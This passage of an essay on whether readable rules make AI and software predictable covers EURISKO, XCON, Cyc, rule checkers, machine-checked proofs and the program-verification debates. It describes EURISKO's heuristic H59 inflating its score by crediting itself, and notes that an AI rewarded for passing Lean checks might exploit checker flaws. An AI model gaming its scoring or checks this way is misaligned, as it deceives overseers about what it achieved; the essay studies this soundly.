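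Lenat was also much more involved than the popular story suggests. Each morning, after about 12 hours of machine time, he removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded ones he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and EURISKO 40%.

### The heuristic that credited itself

EURISKO also gave every concept a Worth between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with the concept's record of usefulness, and the program preferred heuristics with a high Worth. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly climbed to 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a conjecture of high worth. Lenat and his colleagues examined H59 and at first could not understand why it scored so well. They found out by monitoring it as it ran.

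This could happen without any intention to cheat, because EURISKO generated variants of its rules and favoured those with high scores. A rule that added its name to other rules' successes would score well even if it contributed nothing. The 1981 log shows how rules could affect the assignment of credit. H1's action slot included an instruction to tag each task it proposed with "CreditTo H1", so the code that awarded credit was inside the rules that EURISKO was editing. Lenat did not report which edit produced H59. After a talk by Lenat in May 1983, Derek Sleeman (1983) asked him in an email headed *EURISKO* how the program assigned credit and blame, which Sleeman called "clearly critical for your system".

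A stranger failure came from what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment" by the program. EURISKO produced a heuristic that judged all machine-made heuristics terrible and called for their elimination. Since this heuristic was itself machine-made, it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted, which Lenat attributed to luck. If it had come last, EURISKO would have deleted every other heuristic it had made.

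Rules like H59 were hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules had full access to its code and could alter any safeguard written there. Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This gave up part of the original idea, that the program should be able to improve everything that controlled it.

The protected code was a simple invariant, since it stayed the same whatever else EURISKO changed, but that does not establish that the scores stayed accurate. If a rule could still write to the list of discoverers, it could inflate its own Worth without changing the code that calculated Worth. Lenat gave no details of what the protected code checked, and he reported no test or proof that it worked. Attempts to prove that an agent's goals survive self-modification, and general theories of agents that corrupt their own utility measure, came decades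 later.

H59 was close to the best case for legibility, since Lenat had designed the language it was written in and he and his colleagues could read it directly. They still needed to watch it run to see what it was doing. Readability probably helped them after that, because the effect came from one named rule that they could isolate, whereas in a neural network the same behaviour might be spread over many parameters. But they caught it only after its extraordinary score had put it at the top of the rankings and drawn their attention. A rule that credited itself more sparingly could have gone unnoticed for longer.

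EURISKO also produced little material to check. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting, of which 11 were valuable new heuristics, few enough for one person to study. A general intelligence that revised itself continuously might produce far more than its overseers could inspect. This is an extrapolation, since EURISKO never ran at a scale that would test it.

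### What others could check

For decades, most of the evidence about both programs came from Lenat, who did not publish their code. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a wider problem in AI research, that people built impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas behind them. According to Liu, their main concerns were that AM's control structure was probably more complicated than taking the task with the highest worth, and that some of the published rules were too vague to reimplement. Liu's own example is a rule that a certain kind of conjecture is interesting if it is "frequently used", which doesn't define how often that is or how much interest it adds.

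Lenat and Brown replied that many of the complaints rested on misreadings, but they conceded that some inconsistencies in the thesis were real, because the program was changing daily while Lenat wrote. The thesis also made the program look tidier than it was. They also acknowledged that turning long pieces of code into brief English phrases had left out exceptional cases. By Lenat's count, the running program had about 150 rules where his description listed 243, because he had coded some groups of rules as single large blocks.

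More importantly for legibility, Lenat and Brown admitted that they had not realised until they wrote the reply how much heuristic knowledge was in the code for supposedly basic terms such as "Similar-To" and "Not-Often". AM's success also depended on a close fit between Lisp and elementary mathematics, which made short programs likely to define interesting concepts. Someone who read only the heuristics would have missed both sources of AM's power.

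Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM's behaviour a success but its methodology a failure, because nobody had done the follow-up experiments that would explain why it worked and why it stopped. In *Discovery Systems*, Ken Haase (1987) considered Lenat's later effort to explain and fix AM's problems unusual in a field where researchers tended to drop projects after a few examples, but he noted that the automated super-mathematicians that had seemed likely after AM never appeared.

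Lenat later said he had kept no copy of AM or EURISKO. In November 2023 a programmer searched for file names mentioned in the AM thesis and found both programs in a public archive of backup tapes from Stanford's AI laboratory. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a password had protected the files until Lenat's death, and that another user then got EURISKO running in a revived version of its original Lisp "with almost no changes". Restoring AM as it was in 1976 is harder. According to the notes to *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, one of its main files is much newer than the others, and the loader no longer matches the thesis.

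The recovered material settles some doubts by showing that EURISKO was a working program, that its heuristics had the slots Lenat described, and that it rewrote those heuristics. The March 1981 log also shows him interrupting a run to inspect the rules. The evidence for H59 is still his 1983 paper, and retellings already differ from it. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, writing for the AI Alignment Forum, compare the heuristic to a virus and say it claimed credit for creating other heuristics, whereas Lenat wrote that it claimed credit for conjectures.

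EURISKO eventually ran out of discoveries, as AM had, and someone had to enter many concepts and starting heuristics by hand for each new subject. Lenat concluded that a program needed a vast store of common sense before it could keep learning by itself, and in 1984 he started Cyc to supply it.

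## Whether readable rules made large systems predictable, 1980 to 2025

EURISKO's rules surprised their designer partly because they kept changing. The results of fixed rules can be just as hard to predict, even when there are only two rules. One such procedure starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1.

From 26 this takes 10 steps, and from 28 it takes 18. From 27 it takes 111, and the numbers climb to 9,232 on the way. The German mathematician Lothar Collatz began studying the process in the 1930s, and the Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Computers have confirmed this for every start up to at least 2^68, or about 295 quintillion, according to *An Explicit Near-Conjugacy Between the Collatz Map and a Circle Rotation* (2026). Nobody has ruled out that some larger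 number grows for ever or falls into a loop that misses 1. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents collaborate on mathematics, still listed the full conjecture as open in the autumn of 2026. It also carries a partial result by Lech Mazur, with a proof verified by the proof-checking program Lean. The result is that, below any large enough limit, at least a fixed fraction of the numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. For 27 that would be 34 steps, far fewer than the 111 it takes.

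A child can follow both rules, but nobody knows how to tell where every number will end up without working through the steps.

### What no general method can decide

The Collatz conjecture may simply be difficult. But in 1972 John Conway proved that no algorithm can answer the same kind of question for every rule that uses the remainder after a division to determine what to multiply a number by. Rice's theorem, a much broader result known since the early 1950s, concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

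No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever open the greenhouse valve. Anyone with such a checker could take any program P that has nothing to do with valves and write a new program that runs P and then opens the valve. The new program would open the valve exactly when P finishes, so checking it would show whether P finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

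A similar limit applies to knowledge bases written in first-order logic, the standard language that adds "for every" and "there is" to simple statements like those in the greenhouse. If a conclusion follows from the knowledge base, a systematic search for a proof will eventually find one. If it does not follow, the search may run forever, and Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no method can detect every such case. Logicians call such a problem semi-decidable. For safety, people usually want to know that a system will never conclude that it should do something terrible, which no method can confirm in every case.

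The standard reply is that these theorems concern arbitrary programs, which nobody has to build. The greenhouse's forward engine, for example, always stops, and proving this took a few lines. Designers can restrict themselves to a language in which every question can be answered, or write a program and its proof together. They can also use a checker that sometimes reaches no verdict, and reject every program it cannot decide. This would exclude some harmless programs but would not contradict Rice's theorem.

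The reply is correct, but designing a system so that one property can be proved does not necessarily make its other properties easier to prove. If the Collatz program is made to stop after a million steps, it provably halts, but predicting which starting numbers will have reached 1 by then is no easier. A language restricted so that every question has an answer also cannot express everything a general system might need. Whether people would accept such restrictions in a large system is an engineering question. The builders of the big rule-based systems of the 1980s mostly did not design them for proof, but wrote rules, ran them and fixed what went wrong.

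### XCON at Digital Equipment

The fullest record on this question comes from XCON, a program that configured computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers choose their own components, so most orders were one of a kind, and some lacked necessary parts or combined parts that would not work together. XCON added the missing parts and drew diagrams showing where the 90 or so components of a typical system should go. McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* how he and his colleagues at Carnegie-Mellon University built it under the name R1.

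Each rule had a set of conditions and a set of actions. On every cycle, the engine compared all the rules with a working memory that described the order and the configuration so far, then applied one rule whose conditions held. When several rules qualified, it often made no difference which went first, but XCON relied heavily on breaking ties in favor of the more specific rule.

Adding a rule can therefore stop an existing one from applying. A greenhouse controller of this kind might have the rule "if the current job is watering and the soil is dry, open the valve". Someone later adds "if the current job is watering, the soil is dry and frost is forecast, switch to the job of heating". On a frosty night both rules qualify, but the longer one goes first and changes the job, so the first rule no longer applies. A person relying on the first rule will still expect the valve to open, because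 its wording hasn't changed.

XCON grew quickly. McDermott gives the figures up to 1980. Later figures come from *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a Digital engineer, and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987).

| Date | Rules (approximate) | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype that configured simple orders for one computer model |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version that Digital tested formally |
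| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten version with a few new abilities |
| December 1980 | 850 | Floor plans, special customer requirements and other additions |
| By 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 computers that Digital made in the United States, and some other machines |
| 1987 | 6,200 | After seven years of use |

In the spring of 1979, McDermott guessed that the XCON prototype had about half the knowledge it needed, but it turned out to have about a third. Special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task, and the experts could state these rules only when they saw XCON make a mistake.

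In the formal test that autumn, six experts checked XCON's output for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes. All were easy to fix, and all but two involved finer detail than the company's human configurers dealt with. People at Digital then expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right before long. But from May to December 1980, the factory staff supervising it reported problems with about 40% of orders. The causes were split fairly evenly among five groups, only two of which concerned the rules: wrong knowledge and missing knowledge. The others were wrong descriptions of components, errors in typing in the order, and mistakes by the person reporting the problem. If each report had one cause, faulty or missing rules caused problems with roughly one order in six. McDermott attributed the problems to XCON having met only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Neither the 50 test cases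 nor his knowledge of every rule had led anyone to expect them.

The 1980 rewrite of XCON gives a rough measure of how much clutter had built up in little more than a year. McDermott expected that translating the rules into a newer version of the programming language would take weeks, but he and three colleagues decided to reorganise them, which took about four person-months. The team cut about 150 of the 750 rules by removing redundancy, replacing groups of special rules with general ones and simplifying the strategy. It cut another 150 for more technical reasons and added 50. McDermott thought that experts' knowledge could only come out bit by bit, and that adding it this way was bound to make a knowledge base convoluted and harder for people to maintain. He expected XCON to need more than one such rewrite.

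His account also contains evidence on the other side. Nobody had planned for two of the abilities the team added later in 1980. One let XCON reconfigure an incomplete order using only the parts the customer had ordered, and the other let it follow special instructions for customers who bought many nearly identical machines. The team added both with almost no change to the existing rules. XCON could grow this way at 850 rules, as rule-based languages were supposed to allow.

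Soloway and colleagues reported that when XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of them changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. Wright (1993) gives Digital's estimate as 40% to 50%, and calls the effort of keeping the rules up to date, consistent and valid the rules' most serious drawback. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. Digital designed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor to XCON in it.

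Much of the yearly change came from Digital's new products, which any program for the same job would have had to keep up with. XCON's specific problem was that each change was hard to make. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, traced this difficulty to rules whose purpose nobody had clearly specified. A maintainer could read what a rule did without learning its purpose, much as a student could read MYCIN's clauses without seeing the plan behind their order. Yen and colleagues also blamed implicit tie-breaking, as in the frost example, for making rules hard to predict. In their system, CLASP, each rule calls a named operation, such as displaying a car's status, and each operation specifies how the program should choose among the methods for carrying it out. The program might use the most specific method or, for warning lights,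 all of them.

Such repairs make more of a program's behaviour visible in its text. But Digital's staff mostly found out what XCON would do by giving it orders and collecting complaints, and they needed training to do this. Polit recalled that Digital's group needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie-Mellon, to take over maintaining the roughly 1,000 readable rules XCON then had.

### What rule checkers caught

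Some mistakes in a set of rules are visible without running it, and by 1982 a program could find them. ONCOCIN advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on experimental chemotherapy. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describe a checker that its developers used while they were still building the knowledge base. The checker looked for four kinds of fault:

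- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so that whenever it applies the other does too.
- Missing rules: a situation calls for a conclusion and no rule supplies one.

The checker first grouped the rules that drew conclusions about the same quantity in the same context, then made a table for each group listing every combination of conditions. In one example, the rules set the dose of the drug Cytoxan within a particular drug combination, based on whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. Of the eight possible combinations of these yes-or-no conditions, the checker found one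 for which two rules gave different doses, one for which two rules gave the same dose, and two that no rule covered. It then printed a draft of a missing rule in English, with the conditions filled in and the dose left blank for the expert.

The tool found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, as well as conflicts and duplicates, most of which arose because somebody had assigned a rule to the wrong drug or treatment. It once proposed a rule for a combination that made no medical sense, and while discussing why, the team realised that several yes-or-no quantities were really different values of one quantity. Both the engineers and the doctors found the tables much easier to read than the individual rules, though the content was the same.

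*Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a similar program, CHECK, for expert systems built with a framework from Lockheed. CHECK also looked for unreachable clauses and circular rules, like the pair about the full pipe that put the greenhouse's backward engine in an endless loop. It drew a chart of which rules depended on which others.

These checks have two limits. First, the tables double in length with every extra yes-or-no condition, so a set of rules with 20 conditions would need about a million rows. ONCOCIN avoided this by keeping its sets small. Second, the checker compared rules only with one another. If two rules agreed on a dose ten times too high, it would at most have reported that one of them was redundant.

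The ONCOCIN checker also depended on every quantity having a definite value, which was not the case in MYCIN. The rows of a table therefore could not overlap, and once one rule had settled a value, ONCOCIN tried no others. Suwa and colleagues warned that two redundant rules count the same evidence twice in a system that adds up uncertain evidence. With MYCIN's way of combining certainty factors, evidence worth 0.4 would become 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64 if someone had written the rule twice in different words.

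### Rules that depend on each other once they are uncertain

Accidental duplicates are the mildest form of a deeper problem. In pure logic, a rule means the same thing whatever other rules accompany it. If the soil is wet whenever water flows, and water is flowing, then the soil is wet, no matter what else one knows or how one learned that the water was flowing. People could therefore hope to check a logical knowledge base one statement at a time.

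Rules with probabilities attached behave differently. Suppose that each day the valve opens with probability 0.2, the roof independently leaks with probability 0.1, and the soil is wet if and only if at least one of these happens. The probability of wet soil is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and the probability that the valve opened, given wet soil, is 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.71. An expert could therefore write the rule "if the soil is wet, the valve opened (0.71)".

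Now somebody reports that the roof leaked. The leak fully accounts for the wet soil, so the soil is no longer evidence about the valve, and the probability that the valve opened drops back to 0.2. The rule doesn't mention the roof, so anyone who still applies it because the soil is wet will be badly wrong.

In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz (1986) distinguished two things people meant when they praised rules as modular. Syntactic modularity means that an engineer can add or delete a rule without editing the others, and semantic modularity means that a rule's meaning does not depend on which other rules are present. Uncertain rules are syntactically modular, but Heckerman and Horvitz argued that they are rarely semantically modular. Using MYCIN's certainty factors as their example, they showed that semantic modularity would place strong restrictions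 on the rules in a knowledge base, which they thought practical applications would rarely satisfy.

Judea Pearl developed the point in his book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). To make the valve rule safe, its author would have to specify a conclusion for every combination of other facts that might be known, and 30 yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations. Pearl's solution was the Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which variables directly depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each. In this example, the network would store the probability that the valve opened, the probability that the roof leaked, and a small table showing how the soil depends on both. A reader can check each of these separately, and each stays correct when new evidence arrives. The program calculates the 0.71 when someone asks, rather than storing it as a rule, and gets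 0.2 instead when the leak is known.

Bayesian networks restore much of the legibility that uncertain rules had lost, because they record causes instead of the conclusions an expert would draw. This is close to what Clancey had found missing from MYCIN. But a reader who understands every table still has to work through the calculation to learn what the network will conclude. Greg Cooper proved in 1990 that this calculation is NP-hard in general. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every network, and most computer scientists think none exists, though the calculation is quick for small or sparsely connected networks.

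A network's accuracy also depends on whether it lists the right dependencies. If two gardeners each report that the soil is wet, a program that treats the reports as independent will become very confident, which is a mistake if both gardeners read the same faulty gauge. Comparing the two rules would not reveal the problem, because each rule concerns a different gardener. Someone has to know about the gauge and add it to the diagram.

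### Cyc

Unlike XCON, which dealt with one trade, Lenat's Cyc was meant to serve any subject, so it is the closest thing to a test of hand-written logic at the scale a general intelligence might need. According to Liu's essay on Lenat's career, Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. At ten seconds per assertion, reading them all once would take one person about 40 years of full-time work.

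A single Cyc assertion is readable to someone who knows the vocabulary, though whether its names can be trusted to mean what they seem to mean is disputed. But each assertion also belongs to a context, which Cyc's builders called a microtheory. Assertions must be consistent within a microtheory but may contradict those in another. That vampires drink blood can be true in a microtheory about horror stories and false in one about biology. A reader who wants to know what an assertion contributes to an answer must therefore know which microtheories Cyc used. Many assertions also hold only by default, so a single new exception can reverse an answer.

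The reasoning engine is harder to follow than the assertions. General theorem proving over so many statements was far too slow, so the staff wrote specialised reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. Lenat and Gary Marcus put their number at more than a thousand in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). Cyc kept its knowledge both as logical statements that people could read and write and in other representations that the fast reasoners could use. Whether it found an answer depended on which reasoners took up the question and whether any succeeded in the time allowed. So even someone who knew all 30 million assertions, and knew that a conclusion followed from them, would still not know whether Cyc would reach it.

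Cyc could give good explanations of its conclusions after reaching them. It assembled arguments for and against a conclusion and could list the assertions each argument used and their sources, in English if the user wished. MYCIN gave the same kind of trace explanation, but without the arguments against. A user who disagreed with a step in Cyc's reasoning could point to the assertion responsible.

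There is much less evidence about prediction. There seems to be no published study in which Cyc's staff recorded predictions of its answers and then checked them, and outsiders could not easily run one because Cyc was mostly proprietary. Lenat's account of its development suggests that the staff learned a lot by watching it run. When Cyc bogged down on a problem, they looked at where the time had gone and often wrote another specialised reasoner. Digital's staff improved XCON in a similar way. This suggests that Cyc's staff had not learned from reading the knowledge base where the system would get stuck. The public record is not enough to estimate how often Cyc's answers themselves surprised them.

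### Proofs that nobody can read

A piece of reasoning can be far too long for anyone to follow, even when every step is available and correct. One example comes from a problem about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three positive whole numbers where the squares of the two smaller numbers add up to the square of the largest, such as 3, 4 and 5 (3² + 4² = 5²). The problem is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour.

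In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek (2016) studied whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. They turned the puzzle into simple logical statements, two for each triple, with a variable for the colour of each number. For 3, 4 and 5, one statement is that at least one of these numbers is red, and the other is that at least one is blue. There are 2^7825 possible colourings of the numbers up to 7,825, too many to try, so the program split the problem into about a million cases and derived a contradiction in each. It ran on 800 processors for about two days.

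The resulting proof took up 200 terabytes. Each step adds a statement that a short program can confirm from the earlier ones, and a skilled, patient person could confirm any one step by hand. Someone reading it as text at 1,000 characters a minute, without sleeping, would need about 380,000 years. Reading it would not help much anyway, because it consists of an enormous number of cases that fail and shows no visible reason why the limit should be 7,825.

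People can rely on this proof without reading it, as long as they trust the small checking program and read the few lines that translate the puzzle into logic. This is a real advantage of symbolic reasoning, and it remains even when the proof is unreadable. But the proof only certifies a conclusion the computer has already reached. It would not help an overseer predict what a reasoner of this power would conclude next.

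AI has since made such proofs more common. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for well over a century one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, passed independent checks in November 2026. Anthropic's language model Claude helped develop the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean code. It still lacked a complete explanation that a mathematician could follow.

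Trusting the checker also takes more care when an AI wrote the code it checks. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released the month before, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three papers had already been removed from the release because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But Lean had recently had a soundness bug, and an AI rewarded for passing a check may learn to exploit a flaw in it. The post concludes that Lean code is important evidence about whether a theorem is correct, but that people should run further tests before relying on code an AI wrote. For many of the 722 papers, nobody had yet done so systematically.

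## What a proof about a program covers, 1979 to 2017

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its premises, but people still have to decide whether it is the theorem they need. For a program that controls machinery, the theorem they can prove may be much narrower than the one they want.

Suppose a controller fills a tank with gas. Once a second it reads a pressure sensor and sends a command to the inlet valve:

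- if the reading is above 100, send "close"
- otherwise, send "open"

The specification requires the controller to send "close" whenever the reading is above 100. The proof has two cases. If the reading is above 100, the program takes the first branch and sends "close". If the reading is 100 or less, the specification requires nothing. These cases cover every possible reading, so the program always meets its specification.

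Now the sensor sticks at 80 bar. The pressure climbs past 100, the controller keeps sending "open", and the tank bursts at 150. The theorem is still true because the reading never went above 100.

To prove that the tank won't burst, engineers also need premises about the equipment. Suppose the tank starts nearly empty, the reading is always within 5 bar of the true pressure, the pressure never rises faster than 10 bar a second, the valve shuts within 2 seconds of the command, and nothing else can raise the pressure. At the first reading taken when the true pressure is above 105, the sensor must show more than 100, so the controller sends "close". One second earlier the pressure was at most 105, so it is now at most 115 and will be at most 135 by the time the valve has shut, which the tank can withstand. But if the sensor sticks, the premise about accuracy is false, and this longer proof doesn't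 apply to the tank either.

The original proof about the code leaves three links open:

- **Specification to intention.** A controller that always sends "close" would also meet the specification, though it would never fill the tank. Nor does the specification require any response to a reading that hasn't changed for an hour.
- **Code to machine.** The proof concerns the program's text. The compiler, which translates the text into instructions for a processor, could make a mistake, or the processor could fail.
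- **Machine to world.** The sensor can stick, the valve can jam, or somebody can connect a second supply pipe.

Computer scientists argued for a decade about how much these gaps matter. Better evidence came later, when researchers looked for bugs in programs that others had proved correct.

### Proofs that nobody would read

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, put it in their own words, generalise it and use it, exposing errors along the way, rather than by checking a chain of formal logic. Errors can take years to surface. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. But a proof about even a small program could fill dozens of pages with routine substitutions. Nobody would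 read it or build on it, so De Millo and colleagues thought it could not raise anyone's confidence. They predicted that no automatic verifier would ever pass a real program of any size.

The replies appeared in the same journal that November under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, compared verifiers with compilers. Nobody reads the code a compiler produces either, but programmers trust it. Maurer had the stronger argument, since people now rely on the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples without reading it.

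De Millo and colleagues had a stronger argument about specifications. Someone has to turn what people want into a formal specification, and no proof covers that step. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. They also worried that faith in proofs would lead designers to remove safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language for verified programs, had included no special way to handle run-time errors because they expected verified programs not to have any. The equivalent for the tank would be to leave out the relief valve because someone had proved the controller correct.

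Maurer accepted that people can prove that a program meets its specification but cannot prove that the specification is what the users wanted. He expected a verified program to make mistakes such as sending out a cheque for $0.00 because the specification did not rule it out. Richard Hill, who wrote software for the market research company A.C. Nielsen, thought mistakes in specifications were the more serious kind, since fixing one often meant rewriting much of the system. He cited a survey of 69 organisations in which emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17% of the time spent maintaining and enhancing software, while enhancements for users took 40%.

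De Millo and colleagues also saw no reason why a proof should carry over to a program that differed by even one line. Maurer replied that unchanged subroutines keep their proofs as long as what they require and what they deliver stay the same, so the proof should not need to change much more than the program does.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport compared a program with no argument for its correctness to an unproved conjecture. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he granted that verification had quite a few naive advocates at the time and that De Millo and colleagues had made some excellent observations, but he thought their conclusions about verification were wrong.

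De Millo and colleagues answered that there was no objective evidence that proofs were even as effective as ordinary testing. That was a fair complaint in 1979. Maurer himself estimated that proving a two-page cheque-writing program correct would cost about $10,000, and admitted that this was not cost-effective.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The people who met to assess the threat doubted it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for.

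Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, found no reason to think that a proof of correctness would have prevented the alarm. Designers begin with a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world that matters to them, and use it to write both the specification and the program. The proof then shows that the program agrees with the specification. If the model includes missiles but not the moon, the proof can succeed and the alarm will still go off. Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, wanted his colleagues to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". Logicians had a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but nobody had one of how a model relates to the world. Simulations don't solve this problem, because people build them from models too.

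A specification can fail to capture what the programmer wants even when the model is adequate. Smith imagined a program that takes a number C and must produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves it correct and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but gets 1 and 14. The specification allowed this answer, so the programmer adds that neither A nor B may be 1, but the next version could still return −1 and −14.

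Smith thought attempting a proof was still worthwhile, because it forces people to spell out their model and often exposes mistakes in it. But he put more trust in long use under real conditions, where failures could be tolerated. The missile defence system that the United States was planning could never be tested that way. He gave an estimate of at least ten million lines of code for it, at a time when proofs covered programs of several hundred lines. Better tools have since narrowed that gap in size, but they don't supply what a model leaves out, such as the moon.

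### Fetzer and the machine

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm because an algorithm is an abstract structure. A program running on a computer, however, is a physical process, and people learn about physical processes from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that a fully reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was impossible even in theory.

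Ten verification researchers called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter that the journal printed under the title *Editorial Process Verification*. They said Fetzer had attacked a goal nobody held and seemed unaware of existing work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer replied that he had found the goal in the writings of Tony Hoare, a founder of the field. In 1969 Hoare had written that, in principle, people can work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by deduction alone. Barwise (1989) quoted the same sentence in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, and the mathematician Richard Dudley then wrote in to point out that the quotation left out the phrase "in any given environment". Hoare had meant the consequences of executing the program in a given environment, and the tank's environment includes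 the sensor.

Fetzer had some reason to think people were promising too much. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to Fetzer, McCarthy (1989) described the goal as doing away with testing programs on individual cases. He then listed what could still go wrong after a proof: the machine could fail, its manual could describe it wrongly, the compiler or the proof checker could contain a mistake, or the specification might not describe what the customer wanted. The checker did not worry him much, because it is a single program that many people would use, so it would be worth a great deal of human effort to get right.

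McCarthy also described a program that directs aircraft landings. We can prove mathematically from the program's text whether it sends the right messages, given the messages it receives. Safe landings also depend on the sensors, the radio, pilots following instructions and the absence of planes outside the system. He suggested writing one specification for the messages and another for safe landings, then using a theory of pilots and aircraft to prove that a program that meets the first also meets the second. The longer proof about the tank has this form.

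The logician Barwise thought much of the quarrel came from confusing a thing with a mathematical model of it. Proofs are about the model, but computers fit their models unusually well, so he considered a proof of a program's correctness good evidence about how it would run. It is harder to show that a whole system does its job, because that requires a model of the surroundings and the users, and he thought modelling the solar system was easy by comparison.

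Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so little remained in dispute except how strongly people should state their claims. He was right that no deduction can guarantee the behaviour of a physical machine, but this is also true of an engineer's calculations for a bridge. Paulson (2025) concludes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes all testing unnecessary.

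### Looking for bugs in verified software

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, a small operating system kernel, behave as its specification describes on every input. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory. The work took about 20 person-years. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the kernel's handling of the processor's caches were all correct. A later proof extended the result to the compiled instructions for one type of processor, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct there.

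De Millo and colleagues had thought this kind of result impossible, but seL4's developers kept testing even after they had it. Klein told Paulson that they still test the code that is assumed correct in the proof, versions of the kernel that the proof doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and how it works with other software. They even test verified code, to confirm that the functions it offers to other programs are what they intended.

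The best answer to the 1979 complaint about evidence came from compilers. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program does. At the University of Utah, Xuejun Yang and colleagues wrote a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran every compiled version. If the outputs differed, at least one was wrong. By 2011 they had reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, many of them in GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

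Random testing found bugs in CompCert too. Some silently produced wrong code, but these were in parts that the proof did not cover. In another case, which was a small example of Smith's problem, the model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so CompCert produced instructions that the next tool rejected. After the developers fixed the wrong-code bugs, about six years of processor time spent testing the development version found no more. The same tool kept finding such bugs in every other compiler in the study, though random testing can't show that none remain in CompCert.

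Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) asked the same question about distributed systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. These programs run on several computers at once and have to keep their data consistent even if messages go missing. The researchers spent more than eight months studying three of them, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. They read the code and specifications, interfered with network traffic and files, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

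| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate | 0 | |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's did not rule out carrying out a request twice if the network duplicated it |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program |
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi expected a client's whole request to arrive in one read, and failed when only part of it did |

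One of Chapar's bugs closely resembles the stuck sensor. Suppose a client stores "NA" under some name and then replaces it with "Request". A second client reads the request and stores "Reply" under another name. If the network then delivers a late copy of the "NA" message, the server applies it again. A third client can now read "Reply" but find "NA" where the request should be. This violates Chapar's central guarantee that nobody would see an effect without its cause. The algorithm behind that guarantee assumed a reliable network, but the shim layer sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them.

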